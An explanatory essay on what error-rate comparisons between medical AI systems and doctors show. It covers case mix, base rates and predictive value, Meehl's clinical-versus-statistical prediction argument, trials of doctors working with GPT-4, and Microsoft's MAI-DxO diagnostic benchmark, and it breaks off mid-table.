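# Better than doctors on average: what error-rate comparisons show about whether an AI system is safe or intelligent

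## What an error rate measures

An error rate is the share of cases that a person or a system gets wrong. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine commonly report one error rate for the system and one for doctors, and in many published tests the system's is now lower. Some of these systems read scans. Others are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on text and answer questions in words.

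Suppose that such a system misdiagnoses 10 patients in 100 and doctors misdiagnose 15. Should a patient prefer the system?

A patient who knows only that an AI system makes 10 errors for every 15 that doctors make should choose the system, provided that both figures come from similar patients and were scored with the same answer key, the system's mistakes do no more harm than the doctors', and the patient is much like those in the test. The two figures don't show whether these conditions hold.

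Even when these conditions all hold, the gain is only a net gain. The 10 patients the system misdiagnoses might all be among the 15 the doctors misdiagnose, in which case switching to the system helps five people and makes nobody worse off. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the switch helps 15 people but gives a wrong diagnosis to 10 others whom a doctor would have diagnosed correctly.

### The cases, the doctors and the answer key

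An error rate depends on the set of cases used to measure it, especially the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, common, rare, mild and severe cases. For example, doctors who err on 5% of ordinary cases and 45% of hard ones will get 15% wrong on a set where one case in four is hard, but only 7% wrong where one in twenty is, with no change in their skill. A system with a 10% error rate on some other set would look better than the doctors in the first comparison and worse in the second. Two rates are comparable only if they come from the same case mix, or if someone recalculates them as though they did, which statisticians call standardisation.

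The doctors' error rate is the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. "Doctors" is too vague a description of that group, because specialists and trainees will score differently. The same doctor will also score differently depending on the time, reference works and colleagues available.

An error rate also depends on the reference standard, the answer key that decides which diagnoses count as correct. In medicine, someone has to construct that key, and their choices affect the score. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) tested 21 language models on the records of 1,000 real hospital admissions. Both authors work for Rhazes AI, a company in the field. Their key was the list of diagnosis codes on each patient's bill, excluding diagnoses that were impossible to work out because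 the records lacked medication histories, physical examinations and heart tracings. A language model marked the answers. With GPT-4.1 as the marker, Gemini 2.5 came first, finding 97.4% of the diagnoses that counted. In a separate set of experiments with GPT-4 Turbo, a less conservative marker, GPT-4.1 came first.

No doctor sat this test, so it has no human baseline, and 97.4% cannot tell anyone whether the model beats a physician. It is also a share of diagnoses and not of patients. The bills carried about 14 codes per admission. If ten of them counted for a typical patient, and the misses fell at random, a miss rate of 2.6% per diagnosis would leave roughly 23 patients in 100 with at least one missed condition. (The ten is an assumption, chosen only to show the size of the effect.)

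### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

A diagnosis can miss a disease that is present or report one that is absent, and a single error rate adds these two kinds of error together. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test or reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. A reader who becomes quicker to suspect disease will usually gain sensitivity and lose specificity.

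Neither number answers what a patient with a positive result wants to know, which is how likely the result is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on a third quantity, the base rate: the share of people in the group who have the condition, which doctors also call prevalence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects them:

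$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

The numerator is the share of everyone tested who are ill and test positive. The denominator is that share plus the share who are healthy but test positive.

If 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of them have the disease, the test detects 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. About 8% of the 1,080 people who test positive are therefore ill. In a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the same test given to 10,000 patients detects 2,700 of the 3,000 who are ill and wrongly flags 700 of the 7,000 who are healthy. About 79% of the 3,400 patients who test positive there are ill.

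The error rate is exactly 10% in both the screening programme and the clinic, but eleven in twelve positive results are false alarms in the screening programme, while about four in five are correct in the clinic. The system from the opening example could be this test, and its "10 in 100" would be true in either place.

When a condition is rare, a useless system can have a lower overall error rate than a useful one. If 1% of people have a disease, a system that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. It makes a tenth as many errors as the test just described and has perfect specificity, but its sensitivity is zero because it misses everyone who has the disease.

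Sensitivity alone can also mislead, because a model can raise it by guessing more diagnoses. Sarvari and Al-fagih have decent reasons for scoring their models only on sensitivity, which they call the hit rate. Every patient is free of nearly every known disease, so specificity across all diseases is close to 100% whatever the model does. They also can't count false alarms properly, because a bill doesn't list every condition a patient has. But one of their prompts asked for as many potential diagnoses as possible, and the main limit on guessing was a cap on the length of the answer.

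### How often doctors are wrong in practice

Outside a test, researchers have no list of correct diagnoses to check doctors against, so they have to infer errors from evidence left afterwards. They also don't fully agree on what counts as an error. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* notes that there is no universal definition and quotes the most established one, from the US National Academy of Medicine, under which doctors err if they fail to reach an accurate explanation of the patient's problem in time or fail to communicate it to the patient. This definition counts late diagnoses as errors, along with correct diagnoses that patients are never told about. Almost no test of an AI system on written cases could detect either kind of error.

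One method is chart review, in which clinicians read past patients' records and judge whether the evidence for the diagnosis was there earlier. Such studies are the basis for the most quoted figure, from the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), that 5% of US adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error. The report calls this estimate conservative. The share is higher among hospital patients. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a retrospective study, found diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%, the same rate as in the opening example. Five of the 52 suffered major harm, and nine suffered none.

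Autopsy provides a more reliable diagnosis to check against, but only for patients who have died. The National Academies concluded from decades of autopsy studies that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. Sarvari and Al-fagih misstate this share of deaths as a share of patients when they open their abstract by saying that one patient in ten dies because of a diagnostic error.

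A third approach is to count patients who were sent home and soon came back. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, examined 302,837 emergency hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions, such as stroke and heart attack, under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In 4.5% of them, an emergency department had seen the patient and sent them home within the previous nine days. Some of those visits were unrelated to the later illness, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which similar patients had made such a visit before a randomly chosen date (1.2%), which left 3.2% after rounding. With a 30-day window, the adjusted figure was 5.3%. By condition, it ranged from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess.

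Lin and colleagues call these "potential" errors because insurance claims don't show what the first doctor saw. Their findings also give a reason to be careful with averages. Among patients with bleeding in the brain, 31.5% of those a department had first sent home died within 30 days, compared with 37.5% of those admitted at once. Milder cases are easier to miss and less likely to kill, so the errors were concentrated among them, and the lower death rate isn't evidence that the delay helped.

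Malpractice claims are the fourth source and the weakest for this purpose. They can show which diseases lead to expensive mistakes, but they don't include the total number of cases needed to calculate an error rate. Emergency physicians pointed this out in a dispute that shows how uncertain these estimates can be.

Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues (2022) reviewed diagnostic errors for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in *Diagnostic errors in the emergency department*. According to Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the review drew on 279 studies and estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involved a misdiagnosis, with about 250,000 deaths a year across 130 million visits. Nine emergency-medicine organisations objected in the Emergency Medicine Residents' Association's *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic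 Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They wrote that the 5.7% was a weighted average of two studies, each from a single hospital outside the US. One, in the Canary Islands, examined unscheduled return visits and found a rate of 4.1%. The other, in Bern, compared diagnoses at admission and discharge and found that 12.3% differed. The organisations argued that an emergency doctor's job is to stabilise the patient and rule out life-threatening conditions, so a preliminary diagnosis that a ward team later revises need not be a mistake.

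The death toll was based on even less data. It came from a Canadian study in which one of 503 patients, or 0.2%, died after doctors missed a tear in the aorta. ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, calculated that a proper 95% confidence interval around that one death would run from 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year.

The reviewers answered, as Freeman reports, that they had checked the 0.2% against other data before extrapolating. That rate implied that misdiagnosis caused 6.7% of deaths linked to emergency care, which is within the 5.2% to 13% range from autopsy studies. Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022), writing for the review team, added that the rates resembled those in other clinical settings and reflected well on emergency physicians, though they conceded that the literature was imperfect. The critics have the better case on the 5.7%, because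 the two studies behind it counted different things and the Bern researchers had said outright that they were not measuring error. The autopsy check gives some support to the estimate of deaths, but the range is so wide that a toll nearly twice as high would also have fallen within it.

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same lead author, estimates serious harm across all care settings. It starts with diseases instead of visits. Americans develop an estimated 13.7 million dangerous vascular events, infections and cancers a year. Based on clinical studies, the paper estimates that doctors miss or diagnose late an average of 11.1% of these cases, and that 4.4% of all cases end in death or permanent disability as a result. That makes about 603,000 people seriously harmed each year. Other research suggested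 that these three groups of disease account for 75.8% of all serious harm from diagnostic error, so the paper divides by 0.758 to reach a total of 795,000 people a year, with a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000. About 371,000 of the 795,000 die.

Those deaths would be about 14% of all deaths in the country, whereas hospital autopsies suggest 8.4%. The paper predicts a lower hospital figure because its own estimate covers every care setting, but the gap could equally mean that the main estimate is too high. A more cautious count of the diseases lowers the total to 549,000 and the share of deaths to just under 10%.

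Estimates of how often doctors err include 3.2%, 5%, 11% and 15%, and earlier US estimates of serious harm ranged from 40,000 to 4 million cases a year. Some of that spread reflects uncertainty about the true rates, but a good deal of it arises because studies count different things as errors and use different denominators. Newman-Toker and colleagues found that a patient who has one of the dangerous diseases has an 11% chance that doctors miss it, while a person visiting a doctor for any reason has less than a 0.1% chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis, because most visitors have no such disease and many errors do no lasting damage. The definition of an error matters as much as the denominator. For British primary care, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* cites a rate of 35.6 cases of avoidable significant harm per 100,000 patient-years. About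 60% of these are diagnostic, or about 21 per 100,000. An American estimate that includes errors of every size is 5% of outpatients, or 5,000 per 100,000. That is more than two hundred times the British figure, a gap that differences between the two countries can't plausibly explain.

None of these estimates can serve as the human baseline in a test of an AI system, because the cases and answer keys behind them are entirely different from those in the test. A system with a 10% error rate on written cases would look dangerous beside the 5% for outpatients and like progress beside the 11% for missed strokes and cancers, but both comparisons are meaningless. The estimates do show that doctors are far from perfect.

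### Fewer errors, safe enough, intelligent

People who cite a result like 10 against 15 often conclude that the system makes fewer errors on average, that it is safe enough to use, and that it is intelligent. The test provides direct evidence only for the first conclusion.

The claim that an AI system makes "fewer errors on average" than doctors compares their error rates on one set of cases, scored against one answer key. If the comparison is fair and includes enough cases, the two rates show whether the claim is true.

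Whether a system is safe enough to use depends on the standard applied and the setting. Newman-Toker and colleagues report that medical experts generally regard a miss rate below 0.5% to 1% as acceptable for dangerous diseases. Doctors who miss 11% are far above that, and so is a system that misses 10%. Safety also depends on how much harm each error does and whether anybody catches it before it reaches the patient, neither of which an error rate measures. A system could therefore make fewer errors than doctors and still be unsafe. It could also be worth having despite making slightly more errors, if it is cheaper or available where no doctor is. For that reason, some trials aim to show only non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

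A strong argument for acting on the better average is that patients can choose between error rates of 11% and 10%, while nobody offers the experts' 1% standard. On the 13.7 million dangerous cases a year in Newman-Toker's estimate, one percentage point is 137,000 missed diagnoses. If harm fell in proportion, about 54,000 people would be spared death or permanent disability, so waiting for a system that meets the experts' standard would also harm people. The argument assumes that the improvement seen in the test also occurs in the clinic, and that the system did not achieve it by raising more false alarms. Newman-Toker and colleagues refuse to call it better diagnosis when sensitivity rises by lowering specificity.

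Calling a system intelligent is a different kind of claim, about how it gets its answers and how it would handle a problem unlike any it has met. A glucose meter measures blood sugar far more accurately than any physician could by examining the patient, but nobody thinks it understands diabetes. The system that calls everyone healthy had the lowest error rate in this section. A low error rate across many unrelated tasks is better evidence of intelligence than a low rate on one, because it is harder to explain each success by a narrow trick. But that argument depends on how varied the tasks were and how new they were to the system, and the error rate measures neither.

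## Statistical formulas against clinicians: the argument for trusting the better average

The argument for acting on the better average is much older than language models. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways to make a forecast from facts about a person. In the clinical method, a professional reads the file, often meets the person, and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a clerk could enter a few facts into a formula or table built from earlier cases and read off the result.

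Meehl compared ways of combining information, not collecting it, and clinicians had often supplied the ratings the formulas used. In one study he reviewed, by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results. A formula using only each student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test predicted the grades at least as well. Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, on subjects such as parole, psychiatric treatment and training. The formula equalled or beat the professionals in all of them, although many of the formulas were crude.

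### How large the advantage is

By 1989, when Meehl reviewed the evidence in the journal *Science* with the psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust, there were nearly 100 studies and the result had hardly changed. They wrote that a fair comparison requires both methods to use the same information and the formula to be tested on cases not used to build it. One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis with a standard personality test. The rule adds three of the test's scores, subtracts two others, and counts a total of 45 or more as psychosis. On 861 patients it was right 70% of the time. Clinicians who read the same scores averaged 62%, and the best of them reached 67%.

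William Grove and colleagues published the best-known count in 2000, a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical analysis) of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Meehl's account was a little more favourable to formulas. In his 1996 preface to the book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he said clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the 136 studies. On Grove's figures, the two methods performed roughly equally about as often as formulas did substantially better. When they perform equally, the reason to prefer the formula is that it costs less.

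Why should such simple arithmetic do so well? Most of the formulas were linear models, which multiply each fact about a person by a weight and add up the results:

$$\text{prediction} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here each $x$ is a fact, such as a test score, and each $w$ is its weight. In a "proper" model, a statistician chooses the weights that predict best. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that "improper" models also beat clinical intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. Their weights might all be equal, or might be fitted to a clinician's past judgements so that the model imitates the clinician. It is surprising that the imitation beats the clinician, because it contains no knowledge that the clinician lacked. It does better because it applies the clinician's policy the same way every time, whereas the clinician is sometimes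 tired or too influenced by the last patient.

Nobody called these formulas intelligent. Goldberg's rule beat every clinician in its study with four additions and subtractions and a cut-off, and it is useless for any other problem. Meehl's argument does not require a formula to understand anything, so someone can accept the argument in full for a language model without having a view on whether the model is intelligent by any definition.

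A formula can also beat the experts and still predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the example of parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers' ratings of prisoners had a correlation of only 0.06 with how the prisoners behaved after release, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules reached 0.22. That is a real improvement, but the correlation is still weak, so a prisoner whom the formula rates as dangerous may well be harmless.

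### The cost of declining the better method

At the error rates in the opening example, the system would misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients and doctors would misdiagnose 150. A clinic that keeps to its doctors accepts 50 more wrong diagnoses, and the people who receive them matter as much as the patient in the consulting room. This is why Meehl regarded choosing a less accurate method as unethical as well as irrational. Anyone who refuses the formula still has to use another method with its own error rate, even though refusing may feel cautious.

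The newest version of this argument concerns AI. In a 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues predict that AI alone will provide better care than physicians working with or without AI at five "cognitive" tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the prediction. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

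John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to stay in the loop (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He asked whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. Most people would probably say no, but emergency rooms have doctors available.

Isaac Kohane, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard Medical School, argued in his 2024 essay "Compared with What?" that AI should be compared with the care patients actually get. He pointed out in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) that primary care is hard to get even in Boston. A system that makes somewhat more errors than a good doctor could still leave someone better off if they would otherwise wait months for an appointment.

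Kohane's standard is fair but hard to apply. In most tests, doctors get a written case and uninterrupted time to work on it, which isn't the care most patients get. Estimates of how often doctors err in practice can't serve as the baseline either. A proper comparison would need to follow similar patients through both kinds of care, including patients who never reach a doctor.

His growth-hormone example also shows one way a language model differs from Meehl's formulas. A boy was short and had low growth hormone levels with no clear cause. When a researcher asked GPT-4 to assess the case as a children's hormone specialist, it recommended treatment. When the researcher asked for an insurance representative's view of the same facts, it gave a scientific rationale for refusing treatment. Goldberg's rule gives the same answer to the same scores no matter who enters them. A language model's error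 rate depends on its instructions, so a good result under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

The argument also depends on what the average measures. Many of Meehl's comparisons used outcomes that the clinicians could not influence by agreeing among themselves, such as a student's grades or a new arrest. Much of the recent evidence on AI comes from scoring steps in the process of care, often with simulated patients. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replies to the *JAMA* essay that hospitals have spent decades learning that better scores on measurable steps need not produce better care. For example, a system could take more complete histories without making patients healthier.

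Some of the evidence comes from real patients. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI system to adjust their insulin. These patients reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 for patients whose physicians adjusted it as usual. Adjusting insulin suits a formula unusually well because blood sugar gives quick, clear feedback on every dose, so the trial is weak evidence about diagnosing an unexplained fever.

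### The single case and the broken leg

Clinicians have long objected that statistics describe groups and give no information about the individual. Even if 10% of patients are misdiagnosed, the next patient's diagnosis will be either right or wrong.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied in their *Science* article that frequencies do matter for a single event, using Russian roulette as an example. Someone who has to play exactly once would choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five. A clinician's confidence about a particular patient also rests on earlier patients, whom the clinician remembers but has not counted.

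The reply succeeds against the objection as stated, because a frequency is a good reason to choose one method over another even for someone who chooses only once. But the player cannot tell from the frequency whether the next chamber is empty, just as a patient cannot tell from the 10% whether their own diagnosis is wrong.

Meehl himself described an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the formula, because the broken leg settles whether he will go. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the cases used to build it.

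The exception applies only when the fact is well established, its effect on the outcome is close to certain, and the formula doesn't account for it. A broken leg meets all three conditions, while a clinician's impression that a patient "doesn't seem the type" meets only the last. Grove and colleagues' results fit this account, since clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the few studies where they did better. But extra information didn't always help clinicians, who did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

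The exception is narrower in one respect for language models. Goldberg's rule uses only five numbers, while a language model can take in a broken leg if somebody mentions it in the notes. A model that receives only text still misses anything nobody wrote down, such as the patient's colour, the smell of alcohol, or a husband who answers every question for his wife, all of which a doctor in the room can notice.

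### Which average applies to the patient

A more difficult version of the objection is that frequencies matter, but it is unclear which one to use. Every patient belongs to many groups, and a system may have a different error rate in each. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes and chest pain, for example, belongs to the groups "all patients", "women", "people over 65" and "diabetics with chest pain". Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such groups the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist.

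A system with a lower average error rate than doctors can easily be worse for some patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have ordinary symptoms and 100 have unusual ones. Doctors misdiagnose 15% of each group. The system misdiagnoses 8% of patients with ordinary symptoms (72 people) and 28% of those with unusual symptoms (28 people). Its overall error rate is 10%, against the doctors' 15%, but a patient with unusual symptoms should prefer the doctor. A clinic that could sort patients correctly in advance could use the system for the first group and doctors for the second. It would then make 87 errors (72 plus 15), compared with 100 for the system alone and 150 for doctors alone.

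This does not justify preferring clinical judgement in general, because the doctors' 15% is also an average over groups. The system's error rate can vary between groups without affecting the choice, as long as it stays below the doctors' rate in all of them. The argument for the better average fails for a patient only if that patient belongs to a group in which the doctors have the lower error rate, and there is evidence that they do.

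That evidence is harder to get for narrower groups. If a test included only ten patients like this one and the system misdiagnosed three, a 95% confidence interval for its true error rate in that group would run from about 7% to 65%. The system could therefore be much better or much worse than the doctors. Following Reichenbach's advice would then mean using statistics from a larger group, which are more reliable but come from patients less similar to this one.

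A patient with no reason to think their case is unusual should therefore use the overall average. "I might be different" isn't enough, because all 1,000 patients could say it, and if they all acted on it, they would get the doctors' 150 errors. A patient whose symptoms were rare or absent in the test has a better reason to doubt the average. Meehl's broken leg is the extreme case, where nobody in the test belonged to the relevant group but we can predict the outcome from ordinary knowledge of broken legs.

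### Whether clinicians improve the formula by overruling it

One compromise is to give the doctor the system's answer and let the doctor overrule it. Whether this helps depends on how many errors the two share. In the opening example, if the system's 10 errors are all among the doctor's 15, overruling can never correct one. If none are shared, only one of the two is right in 25 of the 100 cases, the system in 15 and the doctor in 10. A doctor who always overrules the system in those 25 cases ends up with 15 errors, and one who never does ends up with 10. A doctor who overrules it in five of them and is right in four ends up with seven.

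Doctors can improve on a system that is more accurate than they are overall, but only if they correct more of its errors than they introduce when they overrule it. To do this, they need to recognise the cases in which they are more accurate than the system.

The older evidence suggests that clinicians usually don't improve on a statistical rule by overruling it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's article in *Science* describes a study by Dennis Leli and Susan Filskov in which clinicians tried to identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule was right in 83% of cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% without the rule's result and 75% with it, while less experienced clinicians were right in 63% and 68%. Both groups improved when they saw the result, but would have done better by accepting it every time. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians find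 too many exceptions to the rule. They thought that clinicians who overruled it less often might gain an advantage, but said that nobody had tested this adequately.

Emanuel and colleagues make the same argument about AI. According to Medical Economics, they cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved the results when people alone did better than the system, but when the system alone did better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own. They partly blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. A doctor using the system can still do better than the doctor would alone, even if the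 system alone would do better than both, as Leli and Filskov's clinicians showed.

They also point to chess, where teams of a human and a computer were once the strongest players, but computers alone had overtaken them by 2017. Chess is a poor model here because the whole board is visible, so the human has no facts about the position that the computer lacks.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is the most quoted trial of doctors with a language model. Fifty US physicians, about half still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored each case for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the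 final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 74% with normal resources alone and 76% with GPT-4. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8.

GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. The adjusted gap between it and the doctors with normal resources was 16 points, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 because the model had answered the six cases only three times. The scores covered the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so a doctor who named the right disease but left out some of the evidence against the alternatives lost marks. A model can list that evidence without running short of time. The trial took place in late 2023, and newer models have since replaced the version of GPT-4 it tested.

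The doctors in the trial never saw the answers for which the model scored 92%, so the result can't establish that doctors overrule correct AI advice, though people often cite it as proof. They received a chatbot and had to decide what to ask it. Fourteen of the 50 had used it at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap, and that training doctors to write better ones might help. The doctors and the model also read the same written cases, and nobody could examine a patient, so the doctors couldn't gain an advantage from a fact the model lacked, such as a broken leg.

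A related trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, had a different result. In it, 92 practising physicians answered five cases about treatment and testing decisions, with information arriving in stages as it would in a clinic. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

The two trials don't support a general rule that doctors make good AI advice worse, but neither provides evidence that doctors improve it. Leli and Filskov's study is more relevant because their clinicians saw the rule's finished answer, but it concerns a much simpler tool. A hospital could test this for a current system by recording each time a doctor overrules it and why, then later counting how many of those decisions were right. If the doctors were right less than half the time, Meehl's argument would imply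 that the hospital should let them overrule the system only on the basis of facts it did not have.

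## Microsoft's diagnostic system on rare and ordinary cases: how case mix changes a comparison

Meehl's argument implies that a patient should choose whichever method makes fewer errors on patients like them. Microsoft has reported one of the widest gaps between an AI system and doctors, but it first measured that gap on cases a medical journal had picked because they were puzzling. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Microsoft's AI division, reported that the system diagnosed about 80% of these cases correctly, while experienced general doctors managed 20%. A second version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, added patients from an emergency department and found a smaller but still large lead for the system.

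Most people who see a doctor resemble neither group, so the system's lead might not hold for an ordinary case mix.

### How the test works

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes a series of difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which doctors read as teaching exercises. Nori and colleagues built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) by turning 304 consecutive cases from the series, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumour.

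Earlier tests mostly gave a model the whole case at once. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, objected to this in an interview for Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." In SDBench, a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital who has a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and whose symptoms have not improved on antimicrobial drugs. On each turn, the doctor or AI system can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

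A language model called the gatekeeper answers the questions and supplies the test results. It has the full case file, including the diagnosis, and follows rules physicians devised. It reveals a finding only when the player asks for it, and it doesn't interpret results. It refuses vague requests, so a player has to order a "complete blood count" rather than "blood work".

Players often ask for something that the published case doesn't mention. In early trials the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", which hinted that the player was on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues therefore changed it to invent a realistic result without indicating that it had done so. A panel of physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

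The invented results can still make a case easier than it would be in a hospital. Nori and colleagues published the transcript of one case, a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The system identified Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain white blood cells build up in the bones and organs, as a likely diagnosis. It ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones, and the gatekeeper invented results for both that showed the signs the system had just listed as typical of the disease. Real biopsies are sometimes ambiguous, but a gatekeeper with access to the diagnosis is probably less likely to invent an ambiguous result. The doctors in the study used the same gatekeeper, so they could benefit too, but only if they ordered the right test.

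Each case also has a running bill, which discourages players from ordering every available test. A round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and each test costs what a large US health system listed for it in 2023.

A third model, the judge, compares the player's diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 112 answers and disagreed with the judge's grades on five, four of which they thought were too strict.

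### A panel of doctors played by one model

Microsoft's system is called MAI-DxO, short for MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator. It isn't a language model itself. It is a procedure that makes an existing model, such as OpenAI's o3, play five doctors with different jobs:

- The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- The second chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses.
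- The third argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it.
- The fourth opposes expensive tests when a cheaper one would give the same information.
- The fifth checks that the tests exist under the names used and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With only a short prompt, o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that he might have swallowed something in the hospital and asked him about hand sanitiser. He admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

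With a strong model, the panel mainly saved money, and it improved accuracy less than that example suggests. On all 304 cases, o3 with the short prompt was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850. The panel raised this to 81.9%, a gain too small to be statistically significant, but cut the cost to $4,735. With a budget, it scored 79.9% for about $2,400. The highest score, 85.5%, came from running several panels on each case and combining their answers, which cost $7,184.

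### The 2025 comparison and its critics

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They gave 764 diagnoses, of which 19.9% were correct, and their average bill was $2,963. The most accurate physician got 41% right.

The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, whereas the system's headline figures cover all 304. This difference didn't favour the system, as the panel using o3 scored 83.9% on the same 56 cases. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the result.

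Critics had better grounds for objecting to the conditions the doctors worked under. eWeek's *The Rise of the AI Doctor* pointed out that, unlike in normal practice, they had no reference works or digital tools. Nori and colleagues banned online searches because the journal's cases are on the internet, where a doctor could have found the answers in seconds. That is a good reason to ban search engines, but not printed textbooks, which would not have revealed the answers.

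The doctors also worked alone on cases that a generalist would often refer to a specialist. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked each doctor to complete as many cases as possible, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. The researchers acknowledged that it would be unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of cases.

Case selection is a deeper problem, because the journal picks cases partly for how hard doctors find them. Suppose two equally good diagnosticians are each wrong on 15 cases in 100, and their errors are unrelated. If we test both only on the cases the first got wrong, the first will score 0% and the second about 85%. Choosing the cases the second got wrong would reverse the result. The journal's selection is far less extreme, but it works in the same direction. Cases that are hard for doctors are not necessarily as hard for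 a language model, so a set of such cases can exaggerate the model's lead.

None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. Nori and colleagues say they therefore could not measure false positives and do not know whether the system's advantage extends to common conditions.

### The paper in *Science*

The peer-reviewed version of the study came out on 22 October 2026. This time the comparison included doctors who, Lapid reports, could use textbooks and the internet. It also included 325 records of emergency patients. The first two columns of figures below come from ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), and the last column is the difference between them.

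| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist doctors correct | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 published puzzle cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 points |
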